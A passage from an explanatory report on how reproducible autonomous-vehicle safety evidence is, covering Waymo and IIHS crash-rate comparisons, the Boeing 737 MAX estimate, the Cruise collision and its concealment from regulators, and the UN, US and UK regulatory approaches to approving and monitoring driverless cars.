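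| Result in a new city | Compare the new city's rate with the one predicted from the old city | The rate falls outside the predicted range |
| Finding by other analysts | Have independent analysts study the data | They reach a different conclusion |

### Rates estimated before release

Researchers can estimate a crash rate before a system carries anyone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated 4.16 per 1,000 miles after about 6,000 simulated drives, but it gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects, so it tested only the system's planning.

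The second estimate is 38 percent higher than the first. The gap could come from the software version, the simulated traffic or chance. Both estimates are far too high for Autoware to be ready for public roads, so the gap doesn't affect that decision. For a system close to the human rate, however, a gap that large could separate a car that is safer than human drivers from one that is more dangerous.

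### The same input and the same behaviour

Unlike a simple program, a driving system may give different outputs for the same input, because it runs many processes at once and their messages can arrive in a slightly different order each time. For example, if the planner sometimes receives a camera image a moment late, a pedestrian at the limit of detection may trigger the brakes in only 97 of 100 runs of the same scenario.

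Engineers can force a simulator to process everything in a fixed order, which helps them reproduce a fault and check a fix. But the order isn't fixed in a real car, so they also need to run the same scene many times without fixing the order and report how often the car fails. By the rule of three, even 100 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2024 seminar at which experts from industry and universities agreed that safety metrics should be repeatable, testable and explainable. But repeatable behaviour isn't necessarily safe. For example, a robot may consistently fail to detect clean glass. And when a remote agent helps to decide, as in the school bus case, different people may answer the same question differently.

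### The same rate in a later period

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers several times as their mileage grew. The earliest comparison below, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles. Both are peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo has published the later results itself.

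| Driverless miles | Period ending | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% |
| 56.7 million | Not given here | 79% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% |

On Waymo's website, the abstract of the 7.1-million-mile paper gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. Later papers cite an 80 percent reduction, probably because the figures changed between versions.

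Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. Without its 32 percent correction for unreported human injury crashes, the 82 percent reduction through December 2025 would be about 73 percent. Waymo's 95 percent confidence intervals cover chance variation in crash counts, but not uncertainty about the correction.

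The steady percentages are weaker evidence that the rate recurred than they seem, because each total includes the earlier ones. Most of the miles counted in the June 2026 figure were also counted in the December 2025 figure. To test whether the rate recurred, analysts have to subtract the earlier totals from the later ones. Waymo's figures imply about 121 injury crashes by December 2025 and 182 by June 2026, so about 61 occurred in the 100.6 million miles driven between those dates.

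At the end of 2025, Waymo could have used its record of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles to forecast about 71 in the next 100.6 million miles. The 95 percent range, allowing for chance in both periods, is 51 to 92. Subtracting Waymo's earlier totals from its later ones gives 61 crashes, so the forecast would have succeeded. The subtraction isn't perfect, because Waymo added Atlanta to its totals in between, including any miles its cars had driven there earlier.

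This is good evidence that a fleet's injury rate can be regular enough to forecast. However, the forecast was constructed after the event, and Waymo's retrospective studies contain no predictions to score. The miles also come from many software versions, so the figures test Waymo's whole process of updating its cars rather than any single version.

### The same result in a new city

Waymo's results to December 2025 allow a comparison of four cities:

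| City | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 53.5 | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |
| Austin | 10.7 | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |

Waymo's rate varied much less across the four cities than the human benchmark did. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all four, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 28 percent of the time. The percentage reduction, however, clearly differs between cities.

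This affects how a company should forecast its safety record in a new city. Suppose Waymo had used its San Francisco record to predict its injury crashes in Los Angeles. Assuming a 90 percent reduction from the Los Angeles human benchmark would have given about 10 crashes in 37.9 million miles, while using San Francisco's rate of 0.77 per million miles would have given 29. The actual number was about 34, so the rate gave a much better prediction than the percentage. One possible reason is that many of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, in which its car is usually the one hit, and these may be about as common in one city as in another. The human benchmark also depends on local policing and reporting.

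Waymo chose all four cities, which are American and have mild or warm climates. Their results therefore provide little evidence about driving in snow or in London, where Waymo plans to operate and traffic keeps to the left. The Autoware estimates show that Waymo's results also don't transfer to other companies.

### The same finding by independent analysts

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its self-funded study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a preprint submitted to a journal. It covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The study started with 1,692 federal crash reports on automated vehicles and kept 736 after removing duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving.

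Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. The three researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted the 80 crashes they judged "yes" and the 79 they judged "maybe". Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

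The human benchmark came from about 900,000 vehicle involvements in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, again excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 percent fewer (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the judgements. If the researchers had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes marked "yes", the reduction would have been 88 percent. If they had counted all 372 in the sample, the Waymo figure would have been 83 percent higher than the human figure. That comparison would be unfair, because human drivers don't report most minor scrapes, but it shows how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

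*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to check which crashes in the same federal reports counted as reportable. On a similar set of crashes, the model classed 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for the IIHS researchers. If the excess applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be about 61 percent, so the result would change in size but still be a reduction. However, the model was not very consistent, as edits to a report that should have made no difference changed its answer about 18 percent of the time.

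According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo said that the study validated its own finding of 79 percent fewer injury crashes. IIHS's figure for injury crashes is indeed close to Waymo's, but the two analyses reach it from very different rates:

| Injury crashes | Waymo, to December 2025 | IIHS, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars per million miles | 0.71 | 0.28 |
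| Human drivers per million miles | 3.90 | 1.49 |
| Reduction overall | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction in Phoenix | 71% | 81% |
| Reduction in San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Reduction in Los Angeles | 64% | 77% |

Waymo's figures for both its cars and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as IIHS's, so the ratio of cars to humans is nearly the same in both. The figures differ partly because IIHS generally didn't count people who complained of pain but left the scene, and didn't correct the human rate for unreported injuries. The gap is wider for San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 7.47 and IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo concentrated on the streets where its cars drive most.

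San Francisco is the city where Waymo does best in its own comparison, but the worst of the three in IIHS's. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. IIHS's independent study reproduced the finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes overall, but not the size of the advantage in any one city.

Jang also tried a method that, unlike comparing crash rates, doesn't require companies to publish their mileage. He compared the mix of crash types among driverless cars from several companies with the mix for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind.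 This agrees with IIHS's result that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did.

These analysts work independently of each other, but they rely on crash reports written by the companies and mileage supplied by Waymo. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, using the companies' accounts, identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the damage data for his rear-end result. IIHS's researchers had to use the accounts, though people may be harder to mislead than the model was.

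Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because other people have a financial reason to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports Waymo's published analysis of 25.3 million miles, in which its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

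### Outcomes that remain uncertain

These totals are less useful for predicting rarer outcomes. Waymo had 3 serious crashes to June 2026, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent, which is strong evidence of an advantage. But a forecast made at the end of 2025 for the next 100 million miles would have had to range from zero to about six serious crashes, so the rate could have tripled and still fallen within the forecast.

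Waymo's comparison shows a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Austin, where its cars had none in 10.7 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about two over that distance, and would have had none about 15 percent of the time. Waymo's cars also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have averaged nearly six, so the Los Angeles result is much better evidence of a real reduction.

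IIHS's study contains no deaths involving Waymo's cars, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles. Its result for cyclists is also unclear. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later and larger comparison shows 85 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists. Kusano found no crash type in which Waymo's cars were significantly worse, but some types had so few crashes that the analysis could easily have missed a real increase.

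Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car. About 48 percent of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. Having fewer people in the cars does reduce injuries, but that reduction isn't evidence of better driving.

### What the totals leave out

Crash totals omit most incidents that involve no physical contact with the car. A Streetsblog opinion piece lists blocked bike lanes, blocked emergency vehicles and illegal passing of school buses. It adds that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A car that delays an ambulance could contribute to a death without being counted in any of the comparisons above.

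Waymo also counts a crash only if something hit its own car. If one of its cars stopped suddenly and a motorcyclist swerved into a lamp post to avoid it, the comparison would leave that crash out, even if the car had caused it. Waymo does this to match police data, which don't include vehicles that nothing touched. The method is therefore fair, but it misses these crashes on both sides of the comparison.

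A low, steady average injury rate can hide specific dangers, such as flooded streets or a new failure. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet probably had about 1.4 injury crashes a week. It also averaged 1.5 school bus violations a week in Austin. If 1 in 100 of those violations had injured a child, the fleet's injury rate would have risen by only about 1 percent, which is too little to detect statistically.

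A fall in one type of crash can also hide a rise in another when only the total is tracked. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had been in 57 front-to-rear crashes with injuries and 5 crashes that injured pedestrians. An update that prevented 5 of the front-to-rear crashes but doubled the pedestrian crashes would have left the total unchanged. Waymo could then truthfully report that its overall rate was as predicted, even though the risk to pedestrians had doubled.

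For this reason, developers need separate forecasts for the kinds of failure that matter most, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. They would not have foreseen the school bus violations from an accurate forecast of injury crashes. As with monitors, developers can forecast only failures they have thought of.

### The Boeing 737 MAX estimate

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a prediction can fail after engineers have found the cause of an accident and revised their model. It was a conventional airliner flown by two pilots, but it had an automated function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people.

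On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that MCAS used. In an analysis dated 3 December, the FAA estimated that if nobody changed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, which published the analysis in 2019. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the instructions and respond correctly within 10 seconds, despite a confusing series of alarms.

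The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The second crash allows a rough check of the estimate. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15.4 crashes across the whole fleet works out to one every 9,400 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service in the 97 days between the analysis and the second crash, so at the predicted rate the probability of a crash in that time was only about 1 percent. One unlikely event doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but there were other reasons to doubt it.

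There was very little evidence that only 1 in 100 crews would fail. Before the analysis, crews were known to have faced a false MCAS activation on two flights, one of which had crashed. The new instructions made success more likely, but nobody knew by how much. If half of all crews had failed instead of 1 in 100, and crashes had increased in proportion, the probability of a crash in those 97 days would have been about 43 percent. Given a range of 1 to 43 percent, the FAA would have seen that it did not know whether the aircraft was safe to fly for another three months.

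The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, but then had trouble moving the control surface by hand at high speed and turned the power back on. The revised model correctly identified MCAS and the sensor, but was wrong about how people would perform the emergency procedure. Waymo's first explanation of its school bus violations had a similar gap because it omitted remote agents.

### Can safety be reproducible in an open environment?

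Some researchers doubt that safety on open streets can ever be reproducible. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes planning as a search through possible states. The car controls some changes of state, such as braking, but not others, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A safe plan keeps the car out of every harmful state, whatever happens around it. Sifakis writes that such a plan is not guaranteed to exist in complex environments.

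A simple example shows why. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb 5 metres ahead of a car that can slow by 6 metres per second every second. Even if it reacts instantly, the car can be sure of stopping in time only at speeds up to

√(2 × 6 × 5) ≈ 7.7 metres per second,

or about 17 miles an hour. With the pedestrian 1 metre ahead, the limit is about 8 miles an hour. A car that insisted on a guarantee would have to crawl past every crowded sidewalk, so any car that drives at normal speeds relies on most people not stepping out.

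People's behaviour also changes in response to the cars, and new hazards keep appearing. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that nobody has solved the problem of verifying decisions that learned systems make in situations their developers could not foresee. On this view, a good safety record comes from streets, people and software that have since changed somewhat.

The reply to Sifakis is that a fleet can have a regular crash rate even if nobody can predict individual crashes. Insurers can't say which drivers will crash next year, but they can estimate how many will. Waymo's 61 injury crashes, against an expected 71, show the same kind of regularity. Sifakis's argument rules out a guarantee of no harm, which is different from a guarantee that harm will stay within a range.

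The reply holds when many separate causes each contribute a little to the total, and when those causes and the mix of driving change slowly. Common crashes in a city where the company already operates fit these conditions fairly well. Front-to-rear crashes, for example, involve different cars, streets and mistakes by other drivers, so a bad week for one car is weak evidence about how the others will do.

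Past crash rates are a poor guide to future ones when one cause can affect many cars at once. A software update can give every car in a fleet the same fault overnight, whereas human drivers don't all pick up the same bad habit at once. Crash rates collected before the update can't be used to predict the effects of a fault that didn't yet exist. The 737 MAX had a shared cause of this kind, and an attacker who finds a weakness in the fleet's software could create another. There is also no regularity to rely on when predicting outcomes as rare as deaths, or a kind of failure that nobody has counted.

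A new city falls between these cases, and a company could use it to test a prediction. Before opening in London, Waymo could predict that its American rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles will hold there. That would mean about 7 injury crashes in the first 10 million miles, with a 95 percent range of 2 to 12. If the cars then had 20, the American rate would have predicted London's poorly, and the engineers would know to look for what their model of the city had left out.

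## Whether a system may operate while its models are still being corrected

If a company starts service in London to find out whether its American crash rate holds there, it carries passengers before it knows the answer. Some engineers think no company should do this. Others would allow it under certain conditions but disagree about which ones.

A hypothetical robotaxi company has a good record on dry nights and in daytime rain, and now wants to drive in rain at night. Cars take longer to stop on wet roads, headlights reflect off the surface, and pedestrians in dark coats are hard to detect. In the company's city, human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles on rainy nights, and the fleet would drive 50,000 miles a week in those conditions. The engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that their cars would have half the human crash rate, and a 10 percent chance that they have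 missed something and the rate would be three times the human one.

### Completing the safety argument before release

Koopman and Wagner write that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit sold is safe enough for mass production and that, apart from possible recalls, the design will not have to change later to meet its safety target. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) call the corresponding form of approval static certification, in which a system has to pass tests specified in advance.

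Both descriptions come from critics, but the traditional view has good reasons behind it. It keeps people on the street out of the experiment. A company also has a strong incentive to close every gap in its argument while it waits for permission, and that incentive weakens once the cars are earning money. Airliner manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator before a new design carries passengers. The second 737 MAX crash happened while the regulator was letting the aircraft fly on a revised model and Boeing was still working on the software.

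On this view, the robotaxi company must resolve its 10 percent doubt before any car drives on a rainy night without a safety driver. That may be feasible for injuries. By the rule of three, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers after 375,000 miles without an injury crash, which the fleet could cover in under eight weeks. Even cars with half the human rate would have only a 22 percent chance of passing this test, so the company should expect to drive further. But if human drivers cause 3 deaths per 100 million miles on rainy nights, the equivalent test for deaths would take 100 million miles, or about 38 years.

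The company would therefore have to keep its cars off the road on rainy nights or rely on engineering arguments about deaths that it could not confirm by driving. Koopman and Wagner add that few companies could afford to repeat a full road test before every software update. They doubt that any practical amount of validation can complete the safety argument for a car that depends on machine learning.

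### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner propose a different standard, which they call positive trust balance. A company may release a car if it has good evidence that the car's expected safety is acceptable, even though its true safety could be worse. The company must also commit to reducing that uncertainty quickly with data from operation.

They attach conditions to this. Before release, the company has to do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. It has to follow established engineering standards where they exist, and cannot use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for careless work on ordinary software. After release, it has to investigate every incident, including near misses, without waiting for a trend in crashes. All of this depends on a safety culture in which people report problems and managers act on them.

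The rainy-night service meets the condition on expected safety. Its expected injury rate is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 times the human rate.

If the 10 percent case turns out to be true, the cars will have 1.2 injury crashes a week where human drivers would have 0.4. The harm then depends on how soon they stop:

| What stops the cars | Time taken | Injury crashes by then | Human drivers over the same miles |
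|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses reach a trigger | 1 week | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| The company waits for ten injury crashes | 8 weeks | 10 | 3 |
| A regulator intervenes | 26 weeks | 31 | 10 |

The first row assumes 50 near misses for every injury crash. The dangerous cars would then have about 60 near misses a week instead of 10, and a trigger at 18 would almost certainly fire in the first week. But if the unknown fault keeps the cars from detecting pedestrians at all, they may log few near misses, and the second row would apply without the company knowing it.

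### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis and colleagues propose replacing the single decision to release a system with a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context, which regulators and designers revise as evidence comes in. Testing starts in the laboratory, where engineers build a model of the system and its surroundings. It then moves to the real world under close control, where they look for difficult situations. In the last stage, the system operates only as the list permits, under heavy monitoring that the company can reduce as it learns more. A system can also move back to an earlier stage.

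Their example is a drone that delivers packages in an area where a delivery robot works on the ground. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it has to land where it is, and it may land on the robot. Let p₁ be the probability that it loses the connection and p₂ the probability that it regains it once it has landed. The researchers represented the streets as a grid and used a program to find the flying strategy most likely to satisfy

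¬Crash U Goal,

which means that no crash happens before the drone reaches its goal. If the designers assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, the best strategy succeeds at least about 93 percent of the time. Tests may later show that they differ, in which case the designers go back to the model and calculate again.

The designers might then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so a suburb might meet this limit while a city does not. In the city, the drone could instead wait on rooftops, where it cannot hit the robot. This strategy works whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone may have to wait so long that the designers need to add its battery to the model.

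The robotaxi company could use a measured limit in the same way. In an earlier example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needed 25 metres to stop on a wet road. With half a second to react, it needs 32.5 metres. Suppose tests show that the cars detect a dark-coated pedestrian at 24 metres in light rain at night. They can then stop in time only at speeds up to 12.6 metres per second, or 28 miles an hour, and the list might look like this:

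| Use | Context | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, no safety driver | Dry nights, daytime rain | Yes |
| Passengers, no safety driver | Light rain at night, up to 28 miles an hour | In one district, with every near miss reported |
| Testing with a safety driver | Heavy rain at night | Yes |
| Passengers, no safety driver | Heavy rain at night | No |

Light rain can turn heavy during a trip, so the car must detect when it has left the conditions it is permitted to drive in and have somewhere safe to stop. Koopman and Wagner list this kind of detection among the unsolved problems.

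Starting in one district helps less than it seems to, because detecting the fault statistically takes about the same number of miles in a small fleet as in a large one. At 5,000 miles a week, the dangerous cars would need ten weeks to produce the near misses that the full fleet produces in one, and they would still average 1.2 injury crashes by then. A small start helps much more when the delay comes from a company or regulator that is slow to act than when it comes from collecting data. If nobody acts for 26 weeks, the small fleet will have about 3 injury crashes, compared with 31 for the full fleet.

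Dynamic certification is still a proposal, and the drone example is a simplified calculation. Bakirtzis and colleagues cite the staged approval of drugs in the United States as proof that the general idea can work.

### The Cruise collision

Positive trust balance and dynamic certification both assume that somebody notices failures, reports them honestly and corrects them before many people get hurt. In the school bus case, people were slow to notice the failures and to correct them. The Cruise collision tests the assumption that failures are reported honestly.

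On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it usually moved the car out of traffic. It had not detected that a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision. In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet covering 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in spring 2026, that would be once every 3 to 26 weeks.

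Cruise met officials the day after the collision. According to a review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to show the officials the full video without explaining it, but connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The review found no deliberate plan to deceive the regulators and attributed the omissions to poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

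California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Omitting the dragging hid a fault in the software that every Cruise car shared. The report described only a human driver's crime and a robotaxi that braked hard, which is almost evidence in the robotaxi's favour. A regulator who relies on companies' summaries can therefore receive a report of every crash and still not learn that a model is wrong. Access to the full recording would have revealed the fault if someone at the agency had watched it to the end.

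Koopman and Wagner's conditions include a strong safety culture. Cruise did not have one, but outsiders learned this only after the collision. Culture is probably the hardest of the conditions to check before release.

### Who stops the cars

Cruise paused its driverless service across the country on 26 October, two days after California suspended it. Waymo refused a request from Austin's school district to stay off the roads at school bus times. These cases suggest that an operator that believes its cars are safe overall will want to keep driving while it looks for the cause of a problem. They don't show that companies ignore their own triggers, because neither case involved a trigger the company had set in advance.

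Stopping costs the operator money immediately, while people outside the company bear much of the risk of continuing. The operator also decides whether an event counts towards the trigger for stopping, so it could record a near miss as a "normal interaction with a pedestrian" if one more near miss that week would ground the fleet.

Bakirtzis and colleagues don't say who would withdraw a permission if the designers and the regulator disagreed. One solution would be for permission to drive on rainy nights to expire after three months unless an outside reviewer who has seen the logs renews it. Missing or late data would then keep the cars off the road on those nights, whereas under an ordinary permit they keep driving until somebody proves that something is wrong. The company would have to accept some needless interruptions when the reviewer is slow.

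### Bystanders who did not consent

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on consent. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the risks, agree to them and can leave. A passenger can decline a robotaxi, but a pedestrian crossing the road can't choose whether to share it with one and may not know that the service is new.

Defenders can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including new and tired ones. This is a good reply if the cars reduce everybody's risk, because pedestrians would then seem to have no reasonable objection. But total injuries on rainy nights could fall from 8 to 6 per million miles while injuries to pedestrians rise from 1 to 2. People inside vehicles would then be safer at the expense of people who gain nothing from the service. Koopman and Wagner therefore say that a risk target should take into account whether vulnerable road users face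 more risk.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so a public authority usually decides for them. This arrangement is easier to defend if the authority answers to the people at risk, publishes the evidence and can reverse its decision. In August 2023, less than two months before the collision, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, but the state had the authority to decide.

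### The cost of waiting

Delay can also injure and kill people. If the robotaxis have half the human crash rate, keeping them parked on rainy nights leaves the driving to people who crash twice as often. Kalra and Groves made the best-known version of this argument in a 2017 RAND report on waiting for nearly perfect cars. Koopman and Wagner point out that the argument assumes the cars' safety is perfectly known at release, and the robotaxi company does not have that knowledge.

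The example can include that uncertainty. Assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile by a human driver, and compare a year of service with a year of waiting:

| Chance that the cars are dangerous | If nobody ever stops them | If dangerous cars stop after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 fewer injury crashes | 9 fewer |
| 30% | 5 more injury crashes | 7 fewer |

If there is a 10 percent chance that the cars are dangerous, waiting a year leads to at least five additional injury crashes on average, which is a serious argument for starting. If the chance is 30 percent, the cars are expected to be 25 percent worse than human drivers, but starting still looks good if somebody is certain to stop dangerous cars within a week. Koopman and Wagner reject this "release it now and fix it later" reasoning. They insist that expected safety be acceptable at release, and the Cruise case supports them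 because a company cannot promise that feedback will work perfectly.

The benefit also depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, and empty miles replace no human driving. If half of the invented fleet's miles were empty, its cars would have 0.2 injury crashes a week and prevent 0.2, so the fleet would not reduce injury crashes even with half the human crash rate. Waiting therefore leads to more injury crashes only if the cars are considerably safer than human drivers and replace their driving.

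### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose member countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members write the rules into their own law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, says the two have the same technical requirements. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, Japan, Britain and the EU among those that voted for the global regulation, and records that Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

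UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* outlines the main requirements. For the rainy-night service, they would mean roughly this:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | Show auditors how it finds and manages risks throughout the life of the system |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the cars do at least as well as a competent human driver on rainy nights |
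| Credible tests | Show that its simulated rain and darkness resemble the real thing |
| Data recording | Store safety-relevant data and make them available to the authorities |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Keep measuring how the cars perform and report the results |

The rules set no single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They combine parts of the views described above. The manufacturer must present a full safety case before approval, as in the traditional view, but must also monitor the cars afterwards because the safety case may be wrong.

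In-service reporting covers more than collisions. The working group's draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Documents from the drafting also discuss reports on cars that fail to reach a safe state, threats to the security of safety-relevant computers, faulty maintenance or repair, and performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed including a performance problem only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that the risk is unreasonable.

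That proposal would prevent large numbers of trivial reports, but it gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion. The analysis relies on the manufacturer's model of the problem, which may itself be wrong. Waymo's first explanation of the school bus violations was incomplete, so an analysis based on it would have underestimated how often they occurred. An authority can correct such an analysis only if it can see the underlying data.

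Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds cars that don't match their approved type notifies the authority that approved them. That authority must get the manufacturer to make them conform, and the first country can bar the cars in the meantime. However, a car that matches its approved type can still be dangerous if the approved safety case contained the mistake.

### When the rules take effect

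Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. The suppliers' association CLEPA, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), expected them to be implemented around late 2026 or early 2027.

The official notice from the United Nations (2026) for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the day that period ends. The earliest date is therefore about 30 January 2027, so CLEPA's later estimate was right.

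The global regulation has existed since the vote on 24 June, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself, so the US vote in favour has not yet changed the rules for American robotaxi companies. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of the regulation into national law. A member that finds it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

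### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover things such as brakes and lights, but not how well software drives. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It investigates suspected defects afterwards, as it did with Waymo cars' behavior around school buses, and can order a recall.

Federal law would not require the company to get permission for the rainy-night service. In a state with few rules of its own, the company could start as soon as its managers were satisfied. The company would make the decision, as it does under positive trust balance, but nobody outside would check that it meets Koopman and Wagner's conditions. California also requires a permit that states the conditions in which the cars may drive, so the company would have to ask the DMV before adding rainy nights. The DMV used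 this permit, not federal law, to take Cruise off the road in California.

The federal system depends heavily on crash reports. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting them for three more years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Fewer reports of minor events would save everyone time, but those events are also the early warnings that positive trust balance relies on, so NHTSA could lose some of its ability to notice a problem before somebody gets hurt.

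### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Act comes closer to dynamic certification. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and circumstances, and a company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The vehicle must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government can later demand information and change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It could therefore permit driving on rainy nights separately, granting that permission later than others and withdrawing it sooner.

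The Act also addresses the problem in the Cruise case by making it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, and inspectors can investigate incidents to find the causes without assigning blame. However, most of this depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It is not yet known whether a minister would suspend a popular service because of repeated near misses.

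### Who checks a revised model

The systems differ most in what happens after engineers find an error and correct their model:

| System | Outside check before release | Outside check of a revised model |
|---|---|---|
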